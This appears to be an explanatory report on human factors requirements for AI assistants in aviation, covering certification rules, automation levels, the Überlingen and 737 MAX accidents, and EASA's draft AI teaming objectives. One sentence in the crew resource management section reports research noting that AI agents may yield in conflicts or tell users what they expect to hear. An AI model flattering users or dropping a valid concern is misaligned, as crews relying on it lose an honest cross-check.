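# Human factors requirements for human-AI teaming in aviation

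## What human factors requirements are, and what changes when AI shares the work

Human factors is the discipline of designing equipment, procedures and jobs around the people who use them. Aviation has drawn on it for some seventy years, first for the layout of cockpit instruments and later for how pilots and air traffic controllers work with computers. Much of its practical output consists of human factors requirements, which are testable statements of what a system, or the organisation using it, must provide so that people can work with it safely. For example, "A seated pilot can read the altitude in direct sunlight" is a requirement because an evaluator can test it with a pilot in the seat, whereas "The display is intuitive" can't be tested until someone defines what would count as failing.

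Most of these requirements date from when automation followed fixed rules. Developers now want to add AI assistants, which advise a pilot or controller, or act alongside them, during operations. In human-AI teaming, an AI assistant and a person share tasks towards a goal. Aviation built up its existing requirements over decades from accidents, incident reports and the experience of crews. In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, doubts that this approach can keep up with how fast AI is developing. The last comparable change, when screens replaced dials in "glass" cockpits, began with a spate of accidents in which automation played a part.

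### The rule for cockpit equipment

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs in the EU. Its general human factors rule for the cockpits of large aeroplanes is EASA's CS 25.1302, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew*. The rule covers equipment that pilots operate from their normal seats. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, must show that a qualified crew trained on the equipment can do their tasks safely with it, and the rule breaks this down into four paragraphs:

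- (a) The cockpit must contain the controls and information that the tasks call for.
- (b) Controls and information must be clear, precise enough for the task and within reach when the crew need them, and must let the crew see the effects of their own actions where safety depends on it.
- (c) The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the crew must be able to intervene.
- (d) As far as practicable, the equipment must let the crew manage the errors that one can reasonably expect of them.

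Certification specifications such as this one are technical standards, not laws, but they become binding when EASA writes the applicable ones into the certification basis of each new aircraft type. The manufacturer must then meet them or show equivalent safety. The American counterpart, *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, is a federal regulation, and the Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013) describes one acceptable way to comply.

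To show compliance, a manufacturer first states what each control, display and automatic function is for and which crew tasks it supports. Under EASA's guidance, these purposes must be specific. A manufacturer who claims that a new display will "enhance situation awareness" has to explain how, since a terrain map and a primary flight display both do so in different ways. The manufacturer then judges how novel and complex each feature is and how tightly it connects with other systems. A function that is both new and complex needs much more evidence than a familiar knob. EASA and the manufacturer agree in advance which analyses and evaluations will count as evidence, and record this in a certification plan.

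Paragraph (d) is based on the premise that good crews with good equipment still make errors. A design can satisfy it by helping the crew detect an error and recover, by making the error's effects evident while safe flight is still possible, by discouraging the error with guards or confirmation steps, or by using system logic to block its effects. According to the guidance, these protections can be excessive. For example, if the engine shutdown controls have too many guards, a crew might not be able to shut down an engine in the time available.

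The rule assumes a trained crew and does not cover training itself. EASA's guidance acknowledges that designs known to invite error were approved in the past on the grounds that training or procedures would compensate, and it calls this often inappropriate. This matters for AI assistants because it is tempting to rely on crews to learn a system's quirks, even though the manufacturer cannot list them all.

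### The process for air traffic control

Air traffic management has no exact equivalent. The nearest thing is the Human Performance Assessment Process of SESAR, the European programme that develops new air traffic technology. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2011) describes a method built on arguments and evidence. A project team states a claim about human performance, for instance that controllers can take over safely when a tool fails, and then has to prove it. The claims fall into four areas:

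- human roles, meaning who does what and who answers for it;
- the human and the system, which is largely a matter of the interface;
- teams and communication;
- transition factors, meaning what the move into operations demands, including whether staff find the change acceptable.

The team describes the present operation and the proposed change, works out how the change would affect people, improves and tests the concept, and decides whether it is ready for the next phase of development. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 10.02a SPR/INTEROP-OSED Template for V3* records all four steps for a proposal to help controllers keep aircraft apart.

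Only projects inside SESAR have to follow the process. In *Human factors integration in ATM change management* (2022), the Expert Group of the Human Dimension, which advises the European Commission, could not point to any published study showing that air navigation service providers, the organisations that run air traffic control, apply it uniformly. Regulation 2017/373 binds those providers, but its section on human factors covers only stress, fatigue and psychoactive substances. Elsewhere it requires air traffic service providers to consider the human element when they assess the safety of a change, but it doesn't prescribe a method. The EU has since adopted rules for certifying air traffic equipment, as EASA notes in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024). Even so, providers introducing tools for controllers have had much more latitude than cockpit manufacturers,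 which have to prove to an outside authority that crews can understand and correct the equipment.

The Expert Group offers limited evidence on whether this latitude does harm. Its members described eleven changes from their own careers, and in seven, the people affected had performance problems after the change went live. Members chose the cases themselves, so this proportion doesn't show how often changes cause such problems. The group also cites a 1999 EUROCONTROL estimate that a design change costs 60 to 100 times as much after delivery as at the definition stage. It found cost-benefit reviews supporting such figures in military programmes, but none in civil air traffic management.

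### Awareness, workload and teamwork

The cockpit rule and the SESAR process both draw on a few concepts from psychology, most often situation awareness. This means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. The three levels come from the engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 theory, on which *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds its own account. For example, a controller perceives that two aircraft are at the same altitude, understands that the one behind is faster, and projects that they will come too close in four minutes.

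Shared situation awareness is agreement between team members on the parts of the situation they all need to know. For example, two pilots need to agree on the altitude the controller has cleared them to, but only one of them needs to keep the cabin crew's last message in mind.

The standard measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Experimenters run a simulation, freeze it at moments the participants cannot predict, and blank the displays. They ask questions at each of Endsley's levels: where the nearest aircraft is, whether it is a threat, and where it will be in two minutes. They then score the answers against the simulator's data. The technique works well for facts about the outside world. It is less obvious how to score whether a pilot understands why a machine recommended something, and Kirwan sees no straightforward metric for how easily a crew can make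 sense of a confusing event. He would rely on realistic simulations of abnormal events, followed by debriefings.

Mental workload is the demand of a task relative to the person's capacity to meet it. Too little can be as harmful as too much, and Kirwan expects AI to bring more of both, with longer quiet periods and a rush of work if the AI suddenly stops functioning. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it against other evidence. A pilot may follow a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the system raised no alert.

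The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in the 1980s why such difficulties persist. Her "ironies of automation" start with designers automating what they can and leaving the operator the rest, which includes taking over when the automation fails. The operator then spends long hours monitoring and gets little practice at the automated task, which can lead to skill fade, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Yet the operator has to take over in the situations the automation couldn't handle, so a more automated job can require more training than the manual one did.

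Crew resource management is training in how crews communicate, lead, cross-check and decide. It grew out of two accidents. In 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on the runway at Tenerife, and in 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 crashed after its crew ran out of fuel while working on a landing gear problem. In both cockpits, a flight engineer voiced a concern, but the captain did not change his plan. The training teaches junior crew members to press such concerns and captains to listen. An AI assistant does not fit easily into this approach. Lou and colleagues, writing about AI agents in general rather than aircraft equipment, observe that agents may give way in a conflict or tell users what they expect to hear, whereas a captain needs a first officer to speak up and persist.

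### From Sheridan's ten levels to EASA's six

The engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten levels of automation are the classic way to grade how much the person still does. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts by itself. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its own logic determines that it should at level 9. At level 10 it leaves the person out altogether.

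If a controller is too busy to respond, a level 6 system, unlike a level 5 system, will act anyway. Whether a veto gives real control therefore depends on how long the window lasts and what else the controller has to do during it.

EASA's scale in the 2024 Concept Paper applies only to systems that contain machine learning, so an automatic landing system built from fixed rules has no AI level. The scale is based on authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without the other team member's approval. The "end user" is the pilot or controller who works with the system during operations.

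| Level | What the AI does | End user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers, organises or analyses information | Full | Prediction of an aircraft's climb or descent rate |
| 1B, assistance | Supports the choice between options | Full | Suggestion of a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or amends |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides or acts under the end user's direction | Full | AI-based automatic landing, which the pilot can break off |
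| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under the end user's supervision | Partial | Virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; the end user can override for safety after an alert | Limited | Drone fleet whose supervisor can end one drone's flight |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no end user involved | None | EASA gives none; a drone flight that nobody monitors would fit |

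A system's level is permanent and is set by the most it can do, but its degree of automation, in Sheridan's sense, can change from one phase of a flight to the next.

The division within Level 2 matters most for teaming. In cooperation (Level 2A), the AI helps the end user reach their own goal by carrying out tasks under a division of work fixed in advance, and it reports what it did. The two need not share situation awareness. In collaboration (Level 2B), the AI and the person pursue a common goal, share situation awareness, negotiate, and can change the division of work as they go. EASA calls the tasks that the AI holds at a given moment the task allocation pattern, which can differ between phases of flight such as the initial climb and the cruise. In one of EASA's examples, a pilot and an AI descend an aircraft together. The AI manages speed through the throttles and airbrakes, while the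 pilot manages attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone, because only one of them can hold a task at a time. Under cooperation, the designers would have fixed that split beforehand, whereas under collaboration the pilot and the AI could change it during the descent.

EASA uses the term "situation representation" for the machine's counterpart of situation awareness, and does not hold that the machine is aware of anything. It keeps the term "shared situation awareness" only for ease of reading.

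None of this is binding yet. EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025, and in June 2026 it published a draft third issue of the Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 (EASA, 2026). EASA's paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September also lists a Level 0, for AI that processes information without dealing directly with an end user (EASA, 2026). The 2024 paper uses "human-AI teaming" for all of Level 2, while the newer documents use the terms "cooperation" and "collaboration" instead.

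### Where learned systems strain the requirements

In conventional software, engineers write the rules. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit a body of examples, and nobody writes down the rule that results. The lack of a written rule is not in itself a problem for pilots, who do not trace the code of a conventional autopilot either. Under EASA's guidance on CS 25.1302, the crew should be able to tell what the system is doing and why, but much of its internal logic can stay out of sight. Paragraph (c) requires that a crew can remember enough about the system to predict what it will do.

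When an automated system follows fixed rules, an engineer can explain its behaviour in a manual and an instructor can teach it. Even this has often gone badly, and the guidance mentions automated systems whose mode changes crews neither understood nor expected. With a learned model, there may be no short rule to teach. Kirwan argues that no amount of theoretical training would let pilots follow how such a system reached its answer unless the system also explained it. He sees this difficulty even at Level 1B, where the AI only advises. He and EASA favour operational explainability, which means giving end users explanations in operational terms, at a time when they can use them. CS 25.1302 does not require this.

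A learned system's performance also depends on its training data. It may perform well in conditions the data covered and badly in others, and the display may not show when the system has moved from one to the other. EASA adds that developers may be unable to specify such behaviour fully in requirements, that it can be sensitive to changes in the operating context, and that people may trust the outputs too much or too little. For this reason, under the 2024 Concept Paper, applicants would define an operational domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The paper covers only models that developers freeze before approval, so a pilot's assistant would not keep learning between flights. Operating conditions can still change after a model is frozen, for example through new procedures or a different mix of traffic, and a crew's past experience may then mislead them about its reliability.

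The largest change from present practice is AI that acts on its own initiative. As of 2025, by Kirwan's account, no AI-based system in civil aviation shared tasks with pilots or controllers on its own initiative, negotiated with them or changed priorities. He places the critical threshold between Levels 2A and 2B, and the wording of CS 25.1302 shows why. Paragraph (b) requires that the crew can see the effects of their own actions, but an assistant that takes over a task produces effects that no crew action started. Only the broad language on predictable behaviour in paragraph (c) covers those effects. Paragraph (d) covers crew errors, which do not include a plausible but wrong recommendation from an assistant that is working as designed. It is hard to call such a recommendation an equipment failure either. The crew would still have to catch it, and at Level 2 EASA holds the end user accountable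 for the outcome.

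## Überlingen and the 737 MAX: accidents over authority, information and training

The automated systems involved in the mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 used fixed rules, not machine learning, and largely worked as their engineers had intended. The problems were in how people were supposed to work with them. At Überlingen, nobody had made it clear whether pilots should obey the collision avoidance system or the controller. The 737 MAX design relied on pilots to correct a function that their manuals did not describe. Both problems could recur with an AI assistant.

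### Überlingen: opposite orders to one crew

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last defence when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Its onboard computer interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and recalculates every second how soon each will be at its closest. At cruising altitude, it issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") 48 seconds before that point. At 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend. The pilots fly the manoeuvre by hand, and the calculations assume they begin within five seconds.

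On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance, under the control of the Zurich centre. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders, radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. The timeline below follows its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

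| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both cockpits. |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. The message takes almost eight seconds. |
| 36 | The Tupolev's crew begin to descend. At the same moment, TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS is calling for a climb. The pilot in command answers: "He is guiding us down." |
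| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it. |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing, which is already descending, to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio. The controller does not notice the message. |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. TCAS can reverse its instructions when a crew flies the wrong way, but the version on board did so only if the aircraft it would now tell to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. The two aircraft had descended almost in parallel, so this condition was not met.

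The controller had no display of the TCAS orders. The equipment could have sent them to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated the link, so he depended on the pilots to tell him by radio. The Boeing's crew did so 23 seconds after their order, as soon as the frequency was free. Both pilots began speaking at once, which made the start of the message unintelligible, and the rest coincided with a call from an Airbus on the controller's other frequency. By then he had seen the Tupolev descending and had turned back to the Airbus. International rules required a controller to leave an aircraft alone once its pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but this protection depended on the controller receiving the report.

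He was also working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Technicians were modifying the radar system that night, and their work had disabled the visual conflict alert on his screen. Nothing on the screen showed that the alert was missing, and he did not know. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also out. A controller in Karlsruhe, whose conflict alert had gone off about two minutes before the collision, tried repeatedly to phone Zurich but could not get through.

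### What the rules said about precedence

The Tupolev's crew had two orders and no consistent rule for choosing between them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had published a warning that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS order, but it was in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications. ICAO's procedures for flight crews left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict, and did not cover a TCAS order and a controller's instruction arriving together. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, although elsewhere it included an instruction to follow a TCAS order that conflicted with a clearance.

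The Tupolev's operations manual was no clearer, and a pilot could have used it to justify following either the controller or TCAS. It ranked visual lookout and the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and it listed the response to a TCAS order under "recommendation to the crew". But it also prohibited any manoeuvre against such an order.

The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to TCAS orders in a simulator, one of them within the previous week. The Tupolev's pilots had taken a course and passed an examination, but their airline had no simulator with TCAS, and neither pilot had ever responded to a real order. The copilot who twice drew attention to the climb order had no official role on that flight. The BFU concluded that he alone had probably judged it correctly, and that he could not get the others to listen.

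The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS order. It also found two underlying causes. TCAS had been introduced inadequately, with incomplete and partly contradictory rules, and the Zurich centre's management had failed to keep its workstations staffed. In the BFU's view, the only procedure compatible with TCAS was for crews always to follow the order at once and then tell the controller. It accepted the principle that a pilot should have the final decision, but argued that in those seconds a pilot has no better basis for one than TCAS provides. This argument is convincing because TCAS coordinates its orders between aircraft, so a crew that disobeys is probably moving in the same direction as the other aircraft, whose crew has received the complementary order.

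The bureau asked ICAO in October 2002 to require pilots to obey TCAS whatever the controller says, and in 2004 to develop the automatic link to controllers. ICAO now gives TCAS precedence, as the pilot-training site Code7700 notes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. A later version of the software, 7.1, is also better at reversing its orders when both aircraft move the same way. But crews may still not comply. In a Swiss incident that investigators reported on in 2013, a crew followed TCAS at first and then went back to the controller's instructions. The two aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally.

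### What MCAS did

In the 737 MAX accidents, the crews had to counteract the aircraft's own automation. Boeing had fitted this version of the 737 with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

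The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS operated. MCAS moved the stabiliser when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack rose above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they stopped trimming. A high reading from either one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to activate it.

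Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The left sensor was a replacement part that nobody had calibrated properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). As soon as the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and the cycle repeated more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few nose-down movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

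The FAA responded on 7 November with an emergency directive that described the effects of a faulty sensor and instructed crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching the electric trim motor off and leaving it off. On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees just after take-off. The recorded data suggest that the crew did switch the motor off, but by then the stabiliser was well out of position and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The motor was evidently on again about half a minute before impact, since the recorder shows two brief nose-up trim inputs from the pilots. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

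### The four-second pilot

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It classed this hazard as "major" in normal flight, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it immediately. Such a classification determines how much protection the design, procedures and training must provide, so the protection required for MCAS depended heavily on how quickly Boeing assumed pilots would react.

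The most detailed examination of that assumption comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team that the FAA set up with experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. In the JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the team traced the timing to FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would travel:

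0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

Boeing judged that a pilot could easily overcome a movement of that size. But the first activation on the Lion Air flight lasted two and a half times as long as the assumed response time, and the crew then had to deal with further activations.

The team found no studies to support the guidance. The three-second figure goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. It was also intended for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and what to do. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even for abnormal events they expected.

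Boeing tested the assumption by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would have done and observing how pilots coped, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by vibrating the control column, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to find the important problem among several others. The procedure for a runaway stabiliser was also a poor match for MCAS, because Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts that stopped whenever they trimmed.

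The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, although one landed safely. That crew flew the same Lion Air aircraft as the accident crew, with the same fault, on the previous flight. They switched off the trim motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. Their flight appears to favour Boeing because it shows that pilots could handle the failure, but they acted only after several activations. Three flights are a small sample, though a few slow responses are enough to undermine the classification when a failure is this dangerous. The Indonesian investigators' final report also called the assumptions about crew response "incorrect", as quoted by AirlineRatings. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) recounts that the investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the dependence on a single sensor.

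Boeing used these assumptions about pilots for all its models, not just for MCAS, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. That makes the case more worrying for future systems, since a manufacturer could comply with the guidance and still base a design on wrong assumptions about how pilots behave.

### Did the human factors rule apply?

The cockpit rule, § 25.1302, requires equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene, so it appears that it should have ruled out MCAS as designed. The 737 MAX was a derivative of a 1967 design, and the FAA's Changed Product Rule allows manufacturers to certify parts of a derivative to older standards in some circumstances. The official record of the standards for the MAX listed such exceptions for about 40 regulations but none for § 25.1302, which implied that the rule covered the whole aircraft.

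The JATR found that the FAA and Boeing had applied § 25.1302 only in part. Boeing did not identify MCAS as having to comply, and nobody assessed MCAS against the rule or designed human factors tests for it. The alerting system also fell short of the latest version of § 25.1322, a companion rule on crew alerts. Because the two rules depend on each other, the team concluded that § 25.1302 could not have applied fully.

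The approval process had another gap. For a derivative aircraft, it concentrates on what has changed and what the change affects. MCAS was new, but it relied on angle-of-attack sensors that were the same as on the previous 737. Because MCAS did not affect the sensors, the process did not require anyone to examine how they could affect MCAS. The team recommended that the process also cover areas that affect a change. An airline that adds an AI assistant to an existing cockpit would face the same difficulty, because the assistant would take its data from equipment approved long before for other purposes.

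No one can say whether a full assessment under § 25.1302 would have prevented the accidents. But the team believed that if FAA specialists had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have demanded a formal analysis, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' control column. The specialists did not know the details because Boeing's description was scattered over several documents, and Boeing had not updated some of them as the design changed.

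### What the manuals and training left out

An early draft of the crew manual included information about MCAS. Boeing removed this information in early 2016, at about the time it extended MCAS to low speeds. It had no formal process for getting its certification, operations and human factors staff to agree to the removal. As a result, the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of the function and could not judge whether pilots needed training on it.

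Fortune (2018) reported that after the first crash, the three largest US pilot unions and Lion Air's operations director complained about the lack of information. Boeing replied that procedures for such a situation already existed. A crew does need to know how to stop a runaway stabiliser whatever the cause, but a pilot who doesn't know that a function exists has no reason to expect it to start again five seconds after a correction.

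The Ethiopian accident shows that a written warning was not enough either. With the electric motor off, pilots have to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser, and this takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further the stabiliser is out of position. The JATR found that the training syllabus for the MAX did not specifically address this. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force on the wheel. Boeing had also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience flying the previous 737, but some airlines had never bought that model, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight was a new pilot who had gone straight to the MAX.

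### What has changed since

Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. According to Air101 (2019), an FAA official told Congress that the system could not operate if the sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it could operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. Pilots can also now always override it with the control column, according to GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*. These changes greatly reduce what the design requires of the pilot, which is a more reliable remedy than better estimating how quickly pilots react.

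In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA on what manufacturers may assume about pilots. It wanted manufacturers of all large aeroplanes to reconsider any safety assessment that relied on an immediate and correct pilot response, taking into account every alert that would accompany the failure. It also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for displays that show a crew which problem to deal with first. Members of the JATR proposed that the FAA base assumed response times on scientific studies and that manufacturers justify them for each failure. Under the existing guidance, manufacturers had to give reasons only if they assumed that a pilot would recognise a failure in less than one second.

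US law has moved partly in this direction. Since December 2020, manufacturers have had to disclose to the FAA any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. In August 2024, the FAA adopted an overhaul of § 25.1309, its general rule on system safety, which the review team had urged it to speed up. The new text brings the assessment of failures closer to European practice, but it does not set a response time for pilots or a method for measuring one.

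### Four tests for an AI assistant

Together, the two cases suggest four questions to ask about any AI assistant before it goes into service.

1. **Whose order prevails?** Every manual and procedure should give the same answer, including for the case where two orders arrive at once.
2. **Who can see the machine's output?** It should reach everyone whose decisions depend on it, without relying on a busy person to pass it on. They should also be able to see when the system is not working.
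3. **Has anyone tested the assumed human response with ordinary crews?** The participants should be airline pilots or working controllers with a range of experience, they should not know what is coming, and they should face all the alerts that would accompany the failure in operation.
4. **Have users been told what the function does?** They need to know when it acts, which data it depends on and how to stop it, and they need practice in doing so.

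AI makes rules about authority harder to set. "Always obey the machine" is a defensible rule for TCAS because the system has one narrow task, acts in the last half minute and coordinates with the other aircraft. Crews have no such reason to always obey an assistant that advises on routes, speeds and failures. Giving the crew priority doesn't always work in practice either, because the AI may already have acted. Suppose an AI is managing speed, as in EASA's example of a shared descent, and a controller asks for a different speed. The crew and the designers need to decide beforehand whether the AI complies directly, waits for the pilot or may object.

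Testing the human response is also a larger job with a learned system. Boeing could list the ways MCAS might fail, even though it simulated them incompletely. An evaluation of a learned system also has to include plausible but wrong advice, and measure how often crews notice it and how fast they react when they do.

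## EASA's proposed rules for human-AI teams, and the FAA's different approach

EASA has begun drafting rules for AI assistants that address several of the questions Überlingen and the 737 MAX raise. The drafts describe how an assistant should share information with a pilot or controller, object to their decisions and hand work back to them. They also adapt the EU's general law on AI to aviation. The FAA has no such law, and it treats AI as a tool instead of a teammate.

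### From the AI Act to aviation rules

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024. It places detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used as a safety component in many regulated products. Aviation already has its own approval system, so the requirements reach it indirectly:

1. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets out the requirements. They cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
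2. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation (2018/1139), the EU's main aviation safety law. When the European Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components in aircraft, air traffic management or drones, it must now take Section 2 into account.
3. EASA prepares those rules under a rulemaking task called RMT.0742.
4. The task's first product is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025.

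The phrase "take into account" leaves EASA room to adapt the Act's requirements. EASA needs that room to apply Article 14, for example, which requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. The Act does not specify how a cockpit display or a control room procedure would achieve this.

EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* set out four subtasks. EASA will write a general framework, add acceptable means of compliance and guidance, adapt the rules for the aviation domains in Article 108, and then do the same for other domains such as aerodromes. The document lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, including those on pilot licensing, controller licensing, airline operations and air traffic services.

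The NPA contains the general framework for AI at Levels 1 and 2. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation period, but comments did not close until March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. As of September 2026, EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal, which Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* had reported was due in 2026. That proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation regulations, as EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

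Linking the AI requirements to existing human factors rules will be easier for cockpits than for control rooms. EASA considers CS 25.1302 a valid starting point for Level 1 and a base for Level 2 requirements. Air traffic management has no such rule, so controllers might get detailed requirements for working with AI before they have equivalent ones for working with conventional software.

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 and two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit base of knowledge. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post that summarises the opening chapters, EASA proposes two forms of oversight for Level 3. A person could supervise remotely and intervene only when the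 system raises an alert, or an independent technical system could supervise instead.

EASA based the rulemaking task on Issue 02 of the Concept Paper (2024), which sets out human factors objectives in full. The objectives below come from that issue, and the final rules may word or number them differently.

### A virtual co-pilot as the test case

When EASA wrote Issue 02, it knew of no compelling Level 2 system outside research to illustrate its guidance, so a task force of its Scientific Committee invented an example called Proxima. It is a virtual co-pilot for a large airliner with a single pilot. It can configure the aircraft for landing, enter the route into the flight management system, talk to controllers and deal with failures. It also monitors the pilot, and EASA's list of possible inputs for this includes pupil size, grip on the controls, sweat and brain activity.

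In EASA's scenario, the aircraft is flying from Paris to Frankfurt and descending from about 10,000 feet when the automated flight control system fails and the autopilot disconnects. The pilot decides to continue and fly the approach by hand, which leaves little attention for anything else. Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot, and it can start a conversation, operate aircraft systems or call the controller.

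EASA would not approve a system like Proxima soon. Developers of aircraft equipment give each item an assurance level, which determines how rigorous its development must be. The levels run from A, where a fault could contribute to a catastrophe, down to D, where the effects would be minor. At first, EASA would accept machine learning only at levels C and D, and models that learned from unlabelled data only at D. A lone pilot would depend on Proxima for navigation and failure management, so parts of it would very probably need level A or B. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's article that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 systems before 2035.

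This limit on criticality is sensible, but it depends on classifying hazards correctly. A "major" hazard ordinarily leads to level C, which is within the limit. Boeing put MCAS in that category for normal flight because of a mistaken assumption about how pilots would react, and the same mistake could bring an AI function within the limit. The limit may also loosen. Issue 02 rules out any reduction in assurance level for the parts that contain AI, but according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Issue 03 would allow a reduction of one level for AI shown to make operations safer overall, except for the most catastrophic failures.

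### What the assistant must be able to do: HF-01 to HF-09

EASA addresses its objectives to the applicant, the organisation seeking approval. For most objectives, it also suggests ways to meet them, which it calls "anticipated means of compliance". The first nine human factors objectives concern teaming and are written mainly for collaboration (Level 2B).

Under HF-01, the system must build its own situation representation from data on the aircraft, the surroundings and the end user's state, and project it into the near future. The applicant must ensure that the system receives the right data for every task allocation pattern and can process them fast enough for the user. Proxima would need to detect, among other things, that the autopilot is no longer available and that the pilot is busy.

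HF-02 requires the system to reinforce the user's own situation awareness. EASA expects people to turn to a system that can follow far more parameters than they can, but it wants the system to present only information that suits the phase of flight, the task or the user's question. During the approach to Frankfurt, for example, Proxima might report that the speed is too high for the next flap setting and leave out the cabin temperature.

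HF-03 requires support for shared situation awareness, in which the person and the system exchange and interpret information until they have a common understanding of the situation. EASA also requires that the shared awareness reflect the end user's and that the system be able to modify its own representation when the user asks.

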